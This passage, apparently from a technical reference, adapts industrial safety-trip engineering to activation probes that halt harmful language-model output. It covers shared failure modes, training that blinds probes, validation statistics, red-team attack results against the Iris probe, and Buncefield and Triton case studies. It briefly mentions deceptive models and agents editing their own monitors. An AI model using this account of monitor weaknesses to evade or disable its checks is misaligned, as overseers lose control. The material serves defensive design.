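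The Association warns that integrating control and safety systems more closely increases the risk of cyberattack and makes it more likely that one team will build and maintain both. It recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams. Control systems also change far more often than safety systems, so a trip that shares their equipment is exposed to many changes it doesn't need.

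A probe on a running model is closer to what it guards than even the common design, because it doesn't have its own input.

### An attack on the trip itself

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety controllers, where they installed malware called Triton. Bugs in the malware set off the controllers' fault checks, and the plant shut down safely. The indictment described in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers meant to disable the trips while everything appeared normal.

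*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the plant had not properly isolated its safety network and had left the safety system open to reprogramming. Support staff at first didn't recognise the failures as an attack. The FBI recommends an isolated network, a one-way link for any data that leaves it, and an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the programming position. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend layers of protection that no hacker can reprogram, such as relief valves.

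For a language model, the probe's weights, the threshold and the stop command all need protection. An agent that can edit the software it runs on must not have permission to edit them. A change to the threshold should alert someone outside the team that made the change, much like the alarm on the controller's key. If the probe crashes repeatedly for no clear reason, staff should restart it and investigate a possible attack.

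### What a probe shares with its model

Network isolation keeps outsiders away from the trip, but a probe still depends on the guarded model in at least seven ways. The faults and remedies below are original to this reference.

| What they share | A fault that could defeat both | Measure that reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The forward pass, the model's run through the text | The software cuts off the start of a long conversation, including the request that made it dangerous | A second detector that reads the stored conversation |
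| Learned concepts | The model has never learned that a new technique is dangerous, so it doesn't refuse and its activations look harmless | A detector trained on other data, or a fixed rule |
| Weights | A customer's fine-tuning weakens refusals and shifts the activations | A permit that is valid only for the exact weights in the test |
| Serving hardware | A faulty chip corrupts the activations, which changes both the answer and the score | Range checks, and test prompts on every machine |
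| Update schedule | A rushed release combines a less cautious model with an untested probe | No release until the trip passes its own test |
| Developer | One team decides that a hazard is unimportant and trains neither the model nor the probe for it | A separate team, or an outside body, that defines the hazards |
| Source of labels | The same judge labels the data for refusals and for the probe, and overlooks the same requests | Experts or another company's model label part of the data |

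Shared failures are dangerous when they are partial, stopping the probe but not the model's output. The permit system turns most of these into delays. A server power loss is not dangerous in this way because it stops both the probe and the model. Separate hardware can also lower output per GPU, as it did in the Iris benchmark.

The dependence on weights is better documented. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. A probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons after the model's weights were compressed to save memory, in 43% after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 54% after fine-tuning a compressed model. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a single update may increase both the number of demands on the trip and the share it misses.

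The damage depends on what the probe detects. Across all the updates, a drop of this size appeared in 57% of the comparisons for probes that detect personal information, 36% for a probe that detects harmful prompts, and 8% for probes that separate dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. Even so, the trip needs a new test after any fine-tuning.

The concepts that the model's refusals and the probe both rely on are the closest equivalent to the shared level sensor. Whether the two fail together depends on why the model did not refuse. If the model does not represent the request as dangerous, the probe cannot detect the danger either, but it can still detect danger that is present in the activations and did not lead to a refusal.

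The Iris results suggest that the second case is common. Iris missed 87 of the 1,282 automated attacks that got past Beam's refusals, or 6.8%, which is close to the 5.9% of harmful traces it missed in its main test. If the probe usually failed along with the refusals, it would have missed far more. The comparison is rough, because all the attacks came from one program and the two tests used different cases.

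A plant engineer would still hesitate to call such a probe independent. Fine-tuning is programming access to the model, and it can cause a dangerous failure of the trip, so the probe fails IEC's test. When one system performs both safety and ordinary functions, IEC also tells plants to treat everything that can impair a trip as part of the safety system and build it to the trip's SIL. For a probe, that would include the guarded model and all its weights.

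Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this is not realistic because high assurance requires thoroughly understanding how a component works inside, which they consider infeasible for trained models at present. A probe on live activations may therefore be a useful layer, but the analyst has to measure how often the probe and the refusals fail together.

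### What activations can add to the text

A probe takes little compute and can trip early because it reuses the model's work. This reuse also means the probe shares the model's concepts and weights, so a designer can't get the full saving in compute and time without making the probe depend on the model.

Gao proves a limit on what a probe can gain. Let O be everything a monitor can observe at the moment of scoring, A the activations, and Y the event to predict. If the model is frozen and calculates A from O without any randomness, then

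I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because anyone who knows O and has unlimited computing power can work out A. Any rule that uses the activations is therefore also a rule that uses the text and starts by running the model's calculation on it.

This limit applies to an ideal detector, and real detectors are far from ideal. In a toy example, a request has two yes-or-no features and is harmful when exactly one is present. The model happens to calculate whether this condition holds, and the result is one of its activations.

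| First feature | Second feature | Activation | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A linear detector that reads the two features can get at most three of the four cases right, whatever its weights and threshold. A linear probe on the activation gets all four right, and a more flexible detector could do the same from the features alone. The activation contains no information beyond the features, but it already encodes the result of a calculation that a linear detector can't do.

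This is consistent with Gao's experiments, in which activations improved on text features in some settings but not in others. Gao adds that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model has a hidden intention, because a strong enough reader might have made the same prediction from the text.

The proof also requires O to be complete. If a text monitor doesn't receive the operator's hidden instructions, a tool's output or the model's private reasoning, the activations may contain information it lacks. Often the simplest remedy is to give the monitor the missing text, and designers should do that before concluding that only a probe can detect a certain danger.

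### Four degrees of separation

Designers can choose how much of the model's work to reuse. The four options below run from the closest to the most separate.

| Detector | What it can see | What it can't see | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on live activations | The model's internal state at every token | Danger that the model doesn't represent | Everything in the earlier table |
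| Probe on a frozen copy | The same text, as an earlier version of the model processes it | Internal changes since that version | Concepts, developer and usually labels |
| Different model reading text | The request, the answer and any other text it receives | The guarded model's internal state | Possibly training data, labels and developer |
| Fixed rule on tool permissions | Which tool the model calls, and with what settings | The purpose of the call, and harm in plain text | The software that runs the tools |

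**A frozen copy** is a second copy of the model that never changes and has the probe attached. It processes the conversation as the guarded model generates it. Until the guarded model is first updated, the two models' activations are practically the same, so running the copy adds little benefit. After an update, the guarded model's activations may shift, but the probe still receives the kind of activations it was trained on. A customer's fine-tuning can't affect the copy either.

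The copy has to process every token, so the probe loses most of its advantage in computation. The copy also can't detect a danger that appears inside the updated model but not yet in its text. A newer kind of probe may avoid the need for a copy. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read each activation relative to a set of reference examples, called anchors, instead of the raw numbers. The aim is a probe that developers can move from one model to another.

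A frozen copy of the model protects against updates, but it is likely to miss whatever the original misses. The same problem arises in plants, where a control system often has a hot standby, a spare controller ready to take over if the first one breaks. Kenexis warns engineers not to count the standby as redundancy when they credit protection layers, because it runs the same program and repeats any mistake in it.

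**A separate model that reads text** is easier to reuse when the guarded model changes, as Duan points out, but it can't read the internal state before the output, and it needs its own forward pass. In Anthropic's cascade, this second model reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates, which saves computing but makes it depend on the probe. To keep it independent, the service would have to send it some exchanges that the probe has cleared.

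A fixed rule depends least on the model it guards. A rule that blocks an agent from deleting a database works whether or not the model or the probe recognises the danger, provided it covers every route to the deletion. It also doesn't need a new threshold when the model changes. But it blocks necessary deletions as well as malicious ones, and it doesn't stop the model from giving a harmful explanation in plain text.

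Bloomfield and Rushby would combine such options in layers. The first guard might itself use AI, with a simpler guard around it, and the last should be a conventional component that engineers can fully check. They rely little, if at all, on the AI itself behaving well. They acknowledge that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings, such as other vehicles on a road.

The equivalent difficulty for a language model is judging meaning. Agents that use tools can have a conventional last layer because software can check a command against a list, but no simple rule can judge an explanation. A trip for harmful text therefore has to rely on trained detectors at every layer that judges content, which makes a strong claim of independence harder to support.

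### Models that guard models

Independence is harder to judge when one model guards another because, as McDermid and colleagues warn, models trained on the same data may share limitations. Safety engineers call it a common mode failure when systems fail in the same way at the same time, for example because they use the same software design. The York group asks whether this concept could help assess the strength of AI guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) had already asked whether "guardrails" was too simple an idea for controlling the risks of AI.

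IEC's guidance on pressure transmitters contains a similar warning. Buying the control and safety transmitters from different manufacturers may have limited value if both connect to the process in the same way, since the same dirt can plug both connections. Two companies' language models may likewise have learned from much of the same public text.

Anthropic makes the guarded model, the probe and the classifier in its cascade. Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe and the classifier on the same kind of data, which was based on written rules, so both could miss a danger that the rules omit. A test set built from the same rules wouldn't reveal this shared gap, even if the two detectors rarely missed the same cases in it.

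Dependence is a wider problem in AI safety. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven methods of making models safe, most of which work through training, against seven conditions that could defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in a model's capability and a model that learns early in training to pretend it shares its developers' goals. They judge that training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of the conditions. Training on feedback from another AI and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are both vulnerable to the same six conditions.

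Representation engineering, the family of methods that includes rerouting, is vulnerable to only two conditions: early deception, and unexpected behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Both also threaten training on human feedback, so Dung and Mai judge that using the two methods together would leave two gaps instead of five.

These are judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They also leave out methods that monitor a model in use, so their result for representation engineering doesn't establish how independent a probe is.

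Their advice on priorities still applies to choosing a second detector. They would often favour a method that fails in different circumstances over one that fails less often but at the same time as the others. In the worked example, a second detector that misses 10% of requests, with a correlation of 0.3 between its misses and the first detector's, lets through 100 harmful answers a year. One that misses 20%, but independently of the first, would let through 44.

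### Keeping probe scores out of training

Developers might want to use a good probe in training, by penalising the model whenever the probe raises an alarm. This would make the trip less useful, even if the probe worked exactly as before.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers in a test, and the probe catches 940 of them. The developers train the model against the probe's scores until nine-tenths of the answers it catches have disappeared. The probe now catches 94 harmful answers and misses the same 60 as before.

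| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 154 |
| Caught by the probe | 940 | 94 |
| Missed by the probe | 60 | 60 |
| Miss rate | 6% | 39% |

The model seems much safer, but just as many harmful answers get past the trip as before, because the training removed only answers that the trip would have stopped. An analyst who kept using the old miss rate would expect about nine of the 154 harmful answers to get through. Using that rate in a layer of protection analysis would count the probe's effect twice, once as a safer model and again as a reliable trip.

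The example is deliberately extreme, since real training would probably also remove some of the answers the probe misses. But training may also make the probe worse. FAR.AI's *All Publications* summarises research in which training against a detector could weaken the detector's signal, although under some conditions it made the model more honest.

A safe rule is to keep the trip's probe out of training. The rule also covers filtering the training data with the probe's scores and choosing the version of the model that sets off the fewest alarms. Developers who compare 100 versions this way may select one whose harmful answers the probe happens to miss. The judge that labels the probe's examples shouldn't also reward the model, because the model and the probe would then both learn from the judge's mistakes.

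Plants have no such rule for their sensors. According to IEC's guidance, sending a trip sensor's reading to the control system through an isolator can even be an advantage, because comparing it with the control sensor's reading can reveal a fault. This is safe because adjusting the pressure doesn't change how the transmitter measures it, whereas training a model changes its activations and may change how they relate to harm.

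Developers who want to train against a detector can build a second one for that purpose, with different labels. The trip's probe may still respond to much the same patterns as the second detector, so they would have to measure the probe's miss rate again after training.

The rule's drawback is that developers can't train on the conversations the trip stops, which are valuable examples of what the model still gets wrong. They can instead train on harmful answers they find in other ways, such as through user reports, expert testing or a random sample of traffic. The probe would also have caught some of these answers, but training on them does no harm as long as the probe wasn't used to choose them.

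## Validating a trip before it is relied on

A trip can consist of good, independent parts and still fail on its first demand because someone connected them wrongly or left a bypass on. Plant engineers therefore validate the finished trip by testing it in place before they rely on it. In machine learning, validation usually means checking a model's progress during training. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, states that a good result in this kind of validation is needed before testing can start but doesn't guarantee the quality of the finished product.

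### Testing from the sensor to the valve

IEC 61511 requires plants to show, by inspection and testing, that the installed trip meets its specification. For the tank, an engineer applies pressure to the transmitter and checks that the valve closes fully and in time. Typing a high reading into the logic solver would be easier but would miss some faults. Suppose the transmitter is scaled for 0 to 160 bar and the logic solver for 0 to 100. Each part would pass its own test, but at 80 bar the transmitter would send half its full signal, which the logic solver would convert to 50 bar.

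The engineers also check invalid sensor readings, loss of power, reset, bypasses and manual shutdown. Afterwards they remove any bypasses and artificial signals they added for the tests. In a separate assessment before the hazard is present, assessors must confirm that the work is adequate. At least one of them must be a senior, competent person from outside the design team.

Validation of this kind can't reveal a mistake in the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident came from a failure to implement the safety requirements. They trace these accidents to flaws in the requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. For a language model's trip, the most likely specification mistake is in the definition of a demand.

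### An acceptance procedure for a model trip

The following procedure adapts plant validation to the specimen trip. It is this reference's own proposal.

1. Freeze the guarded model's weights, the probe, the threshold and the serving software, and record the exact version of each.
2. Write down the pass marks, including the number of demands, the misses allowed, the highest false-trip rate and the slowest acceptable response.
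3. Give the test cases to a team that did not build the probe. Nobody may have used them to train the probe, choose between designs or set the threshold.
4. Send harmful requests through the interface that customers use. Judge the result by what reached the user and which tools ran, not by the probe's score.
5. Repeat some of the tests at the busiest load and with the longest conversations the service accepts, since long inputs defeated some of the Gemini probes.
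6. Break the trip deliberately. Stop the probe, delay it, send it invalid numbers and restart it in mid-conversation, then try the reset, the bypass and the manual stop.
7. Run enough harmless cases to certify the false-trip rate.
8. Remove the test accounts and special settings, and check that the trip now acts instead of only recording scores. An independent assessor then decides whether to approve it.

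If anyone later changes a frozen item, the approval lapses until the team has repeated every test the change could affect.

Step 4 is slow because a harmful request counts as a demand only if the model would have complied. The automated attacker Shade needed about 12 attempts on Beam for each success. At that rate, 299 demands would take about 3,600 attempts. Replaying recorded conversations is quicker, but it tests only the probe, not the stop command. A sensible test would use replays to estimate the miss rate and a smaller number of live demands to check the whole path.

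For step 3, TR 5469 offers four criteria for test data. Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis needs cases, and the cases for each scenario need to cover its reasonable variations. The cases must be numerous and diverse enough. The results should be stable when a case changes in a way a person would consider unimportant. For the specimen trip, such a change could be rewording a request to break into a server or moving it further down a long conversation.

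### Standards for the assessor

An assessor would normally compare the trip with a published standard, but none is ready for this use. IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gave early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds requirements for rerunning tests after software changes, and its first part adds requirements on how independent assurance work must be. But outside the hazard analysis, the series has no requirements for dealing with malicious action, which is the main source of demands on a trip against cyber misuse.

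TR 5469, published in January 2024, is still current, but it is an informative report and sets no requirements. It classifies AI in safety systems by how the system uses it and by how well engineers can assure it. A probe that stops output automatically falls under A1, the most demanding usage level. Of the three assurance classes, Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, Class II needs extra methods, and Class III has no known methods that would reduce the risk enough. A probe is probably Class II at best, because nobody can derive its behaviour from a specification.

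The report also describes something close to an internal-state trip. One of its methods for detecting a possible failure is a monitor that reads a network's neuron activations and switches to a safe backup. The report warns that such signals need careful calibration because classifiers can be confidently wrong.

A successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, the scope of Part 1 includes AI inside a safety function, which would cover a probe, and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, which would cover a fixed rule on tool calls. Part 2 will contain guidance, according to the proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period on the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April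 2026. Carmakers already have their own specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

### How many demands to test

The rule that certifies a false-alarm threshold also gives the number of demands to test. The chance that a trip with a PFD of p handles n independent demands without a single failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use the same expression for a program that receives a series of inputs. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, the tester needs enough demands that a trip with a PFD of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For a PFD of 0.1, that is 29 demands, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. The table also shows how many demands are needed if the pass mark allows one or two failures.

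| PFD to support | No failures | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

"95% confidence" means that a trip with a PFD of 0.1 or worse would pass the 29-demand test at most 5% of the time. A trip that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what share of the tested trips are bad.

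The no-failure test needs the fewest demands, but it rejects many good trips. A trip with a PFD of 0.01, ten times better than the 29-demand test is meant to show, has a 25% chance of failing that test. If the tester uses 61 demands and allows two failures, the chance falls to about 2%.

The tester has to choose the number of demands and permitted failures in advance. A developer who fails the 29-demand test and keeps retrying with new cases will eventually pass. With ten attempts, a trip whose PFD is 0.1 has a 38% chance of passing at least once.

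The specimen's maximum miss rate of 0.059 is also hard to demonstrate. Iris's measured rate at the 5% setting is 5.9%, so its true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. With the standard error of 0.6 percentage points that Alfano and colleagues report, the measured rate would have to be about 4.9% or lower to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. A quick test of this kind also provides little evidence about unavailability, which depends on how the trip runs over months.

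### When the arithmetic applies

The formula assumes that the demands are independent. The Iris test set has 6,282 traces, but they belong to 3,619 groups of related conversations. The 2,145 synthetic traces, generated with automated attackers, come from only 290 groups. If the probe always caught or missed a whole group together, those traces would provide at most 290 independent results, fewer than the 299 needed to support a PFD of 0.01 even with no misses. The researchers allow for this by resampling whole groups when they calculate standard errors.

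The formula also assumes that test demands come from the same distribution as demands in service, and that this distribution stays fixed. TR 5469 makes the same point about error rates in general. It also suggests adding cases of rare events with severe consequences, in proportion to their risk. This is a good way to find faults, but the overall failure rate then no longer estimates the PFD unless the tester reweights each kind of case to its real-world frequency.

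A third assumption is that the tester can tell a pass from a failure, which is harder when people disagree about what counts as help that works.

### Can one probability describe software?

Some engineers object to assigning software any probability of failure, because its faults are systematic. A probe that can't recognise a certain kind of request misses every request of that kind, rather than 1% of them. Littlewood and Strigini, who favour probabilities, report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that some respected practitioners consider them infeasible for design faults and a temptation to self-delusion.

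Butler and Finelli give the usual reply, although they are sceptical about very high reliability. They accept that software is either correct or incorrect for each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so the errors do too. If one demand in 100 is of a kind the probe can't recognise, the PFD is 0.01 for that stream of demands, so the probability depends on both the program and its surroundings.

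The reliability figure therefore can't be assumed to hold in a new environment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

Statistical testing also takes too long to confirm very low failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this, because the common faults show up first and the rarer ones take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood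 and Strigini describe, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure the system had reached by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

The limit is less of a problem for a model trip, because the trip has a modest target and can be tested quickly. At 30 seconds each, 2,995 demands take about 25 hours. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases. By their formula, if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing it even to their aircraft target would take only 16 days. They add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

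Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in 2011. Faster computers had made long tests easier to run, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show, and said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, and showing this by testing would take about 30 million demands without a failure.

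Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 already recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for validation at SIL 4.

Attackers are a more serious difficulty because they choose their inputs. Suppose a trip misses only one kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of demands. A 299-demand test has a 74% chance of including none of these requests, in which case the trip passes. Its PFD is 0.001, well below the claimed value. If somebody later publishes the weakness and half of all demands exploit it, the PFD rises to 0.5, even though the trip hasn't changed. A probability is therefore useful for ordinary misuse, where people mostly don't know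 or care how the trip works, but the effort needed to find a miss is a more useful measure for determined attackers.

### The Iris results by source

Alfano and colleagues report results separately for each source of their test traces. The three outside sources are deployment data, which records models in use, and two vendors. Gray Swan supplied conversations with agents, and Handshake supplied single exchanges about cybersecurity.

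| Source | Traces | Harmful traces detected, 1% setting | Harmful traces detected, 5% setting | Harmless traces flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2,145 | 92.1% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 3,277 | 72.7% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 431 | 77.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 429 | 93.2% | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| All | 6,282 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 5.4% |

At the 1% setting, Iris missed 7.9% of harmful synthetic traces and 27.3% of harmful deployment traces. At the worked example's 3,650 demands a year, these rates would mean about 288 and 996 missed harmful answers a year, respectively. The overall detection rate of 80.2% lies between the rates for the two sources because about half the harmful traces in the test came from deployment. A test set with a larger share of synthetic traces would have given the same probe a higher overall rate.

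Deployment data probably resembles real demands most closely. Even at the 5% setting, Iris missed 7.5% of the harmful traces in this data, above the specimen's limit of 5.9%. Allowing for the standard error, the test supports a miss rate of at most about 8.7% with 95% confidence.

The researchers also trained a version of Iris only on synthetic traces. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.937 at finding harmful chunks in new synthetic traces but 0.698 in deployment and vendor traces. Training on a mixture raised the deployment and vendor score to 0.836 and lowered the synthetic score only to 0.930. A developer with only synthetic data would have seen the 0.937 and not known that the version trained on synthetic traces did worse on the others.

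Varying the synthetic data would not have revealed it either. The researchers changed the model that wrote the traces, the kind of tool environment and the style of request. They trained on one version and tested on the other. In five of the six comparisons, the score changed by no more than 0.012.

A harmful trace is also not always a demand. When it contains only a harmful request that the model refused, the trip had nothing to stop. To estimate the PFD, the tester should count only the conversations in which the model complied.

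### The Iris results on recorded attacks

The Shade attacks do meet the definition of a demand, because the replay covers only attempts that succeeded, which were 8.27% of all attempts. At the 5% setting, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded and were still unflagged by the end of the answer. If only alerts before the answer count, the figure is 0.72%.

The probe cut the success rate per attempt by 93%, but an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. Shade pursued 88 harmful behaviours and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. With the probe, 16 still had at least one unflagged success, which is a 79% reduction in the number of behaviours an attacker could obtain.

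The remaining risk is concentrated in those 16 behaviours. Shade made about 176 attempts per behaviour on average. If it divided them evenly, about one attempt in 32 at these 16 behaviours succeeded without a flag. For each of the other 72, which had no unflagged success in 176 attempts, the same formula as before gives a rate of at most 1.7%. This is only a rough guide, because an attacker that learns from its failures does not make independent attempts.

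Results also depend on how many queries an attacker is allowed. The researchers' own automated attacker, working against Beam without Iris, succeeded on half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each and on 84% within 256. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the query limit.

Shade received no feedback from Iris, so the 0.56% measures only how well the probe catches attacks designed for a different target. The recorded attacks can't show how much better an attacker who adapts to the trip would do.

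### What a safety case can claim

A safety case, or assurance case, is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence for each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it partly because it lets outsiders challenge the reasoning before anyone decides to deploy the system. They classify testing by people who try to break a model as a weak form of assurance, so its results should support only narrow claims.

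A safety case for Iris could use the following claims at the 5% setting:

| Kind of use | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse like that in the deployment data | 7.5% of harmful traces missed | A miss rate of at most 8.7%, if the labels are right |
| Automated attacks by Shade, without feedback from the probe | 87 unflagged successes in 15,507 attempts; 16 of 88 behaviours | Iris catches most of these attacks, but leaves some behaviours within reach |
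| Attackers who can tell when the trip acts | None | None |
| A guarded model that tries to avoid detection | None; the researchers call this an open question | None |

These claims concern the probe. A claim about the whole trip would also need results from live tests of the stop command and of the response to faults.

For each source of data, the safety case should give the number of independent groups, the number of misses and the upper confidence limit. An overall average is useful only if it weights each source by its expected share of demands, and the safety case should explain where those weights come from. Supporting a PFD of 0.01 for each of four sources would take 299 independent demands per source without a miss, or 1,196 in all.

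The safety case should record who carried out the attacks, what they knew about the trip, what feedback they received and how many attempts or hours they spent on each behaviour. It should also include how many behaviours had at least one successful attack that the trip did not flag. Developers should also run a test in which the attackers face the working trip. If they don't, they must state in the safety case that nobody knows how well the trip resists such attackers.

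Sometimes the evidence will fall short of the target. Littlewood and Strigini advise either not using such a system or using it while openly acknowledging that confidence in it is limited. A third option is to accept a less strict target at first, which they consider a social and political decision about acceptable risk. The developer of the specimen trip could start with a small group of approved users, so that fewer demands arise while evidence from real use accumulates.

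## Proof testing a trip in service

The evidence in a safety case describes a trip as it was on the day of the test. A shut-off valve may then stay open for a year before it has to close, and if it seizes in the second week, the plant keeps running normally. Engineers use periodic proof tests to look for such hidden failures. A model trip needs these tests too, although its faults come mostly from changes people make rather than from wear.

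### Diagnostics, full tests and partial tests

Automatic diagnostics detect some failures. For example, a transmitter that checks its own electronics can report a fault within seconds, and the trip is then weakened only until someone repairs it. Brissaud and Oliveira distinguish these failures from those that only a proof test reveals and those that only a real demand reveals. In one of their examples, engineers test a component twice a year for eight years, and the tests reveal 90% of the failures that automatic diagnostics miss. The other 10% contribute nearly two-thirds of the PFD because they can last for years instead of months.

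That 90% is the test's coverage. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, define it as the rate of failures the test reveals divided by the rate of all dangerous failures that diagnostics miss. With coverage C, the PFD of a single component is

PFD ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

As before, λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. T is the time until something else, such as a complete overhaul, finds the remaining faults.

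HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* considers a valve in a plant that shuts down only every four years. Between shutdowns, engineers can do a partial stroke test, moving the valve a little way and back. The example's failure rates are illustrative.

| Failure | Does a partial stroke reveal it? | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| The solenoid doesn't release the air holding the valve open | Yes | 0.005 |
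| The valve is stuck in the open position | Yes | 0.004 |
| The valve leaks or closes only partly | No | 0.001 |
| Anything else | No | 0.006 |

Without partial tests, the PFD is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032. Partial tests every three months have a coverage of 0.009 ÷ 0.016, or 56%, and reduce the PFD to 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would leave the 0.014, so they can't bring this valve into the SIL 2 band, which requires a PFD below 0.01. Quarterly partial tests with a full test every two and a half years would bring the PFD just below 0.01.

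Even a test that closes a valve completely can be partial, because it shows that the valve moves but not that it stops the flow. Valve Magazine (2017) puts the typical coverage of such a test at about 70%. With HSE's failure rate, an annual test and a ten-year life, the formula gives a PFD of 0.030 at 70% coverage, whereas an engineer who assumed perfect coverage would calculate 0.008.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons for incomplete tests. A complete test would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Other tests would expose workers to pressure or toxic material, or can't take place while the plant is running. Brissaud and Lanternier (2009), in *Les probabilités de défaillance comme indicateurs de performance des barrières techniques*, give cost as another reason, since simulating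 an electronic signal is cheaper than applying real pressure to a sensor. They argue that only a test in real conditions could be complete, and that testing with real fire, toxic gas or overpressure would often create more danger than it prevented.

A trip on a text-only model has the advantage that it can be tested with a real harmful request without hurting anyone, because if the trip fails, the answer goes to a test account.

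### The switch at Buncefield

A proof test can also disable the trip. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. According to *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, the tank's level gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because the reading stayed below all of their thresholds. An independent high-level switch was supposed to close the pipeline valves, but it didn't act either. Petrol began to overflow at about 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after six. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

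The switch had a lever for testing it. Normally, rising petrol would lift the tank's floating lid, which would lift a weight and activate the switch. Raising the lever produced the same signal. Lowering the lever was a test for switches that guarded against a low level, but it disabled the switch in Tank 912. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal between tests. The installers left it off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test or drop into it.

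The test result was correct when the engineer raised the lever. The Institution of Chemical Engineers notes that maintenance tests indicated the switch worked, while operating staff said it did not. The test was also incomplete, because the lever bypassed the floating lid and the weight. More seriously, nobody checked afterwards whether the trip was back in service.

Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* covers the complete procedure, from permits to putting the system back in service and comparing the results with earlier ones. The gauge on Tank 912 shows why the comparison matters. It had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and staff often freed it by raising it and letting it settle, without logging a fault. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the operations manager did not know how often this happened. The unreliable gauge made the site depend more on a switch that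 was often out of action.

The supervisors' screen also had a red emergency stop button that had never been connected. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button.

In a model trip, the equivalent of the lever is a test setting. Staff might switch the stop command to record-only mode while they test a new threshold, then forget to switch it back. The scores, logs and dashboards would still look normal. After any such work, someone other than the tester should send a harmful case from an ordinary account and check that the trip stops the answer. The specimen's manual stop needs its own test, or duty staff may discover during an emergency that it isn't connected.

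A better remedy is to make the dangerous position impossible. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below level. Similarly, a test setting can be made to expire after an hour unless someone renews it.

### New weights and old probes

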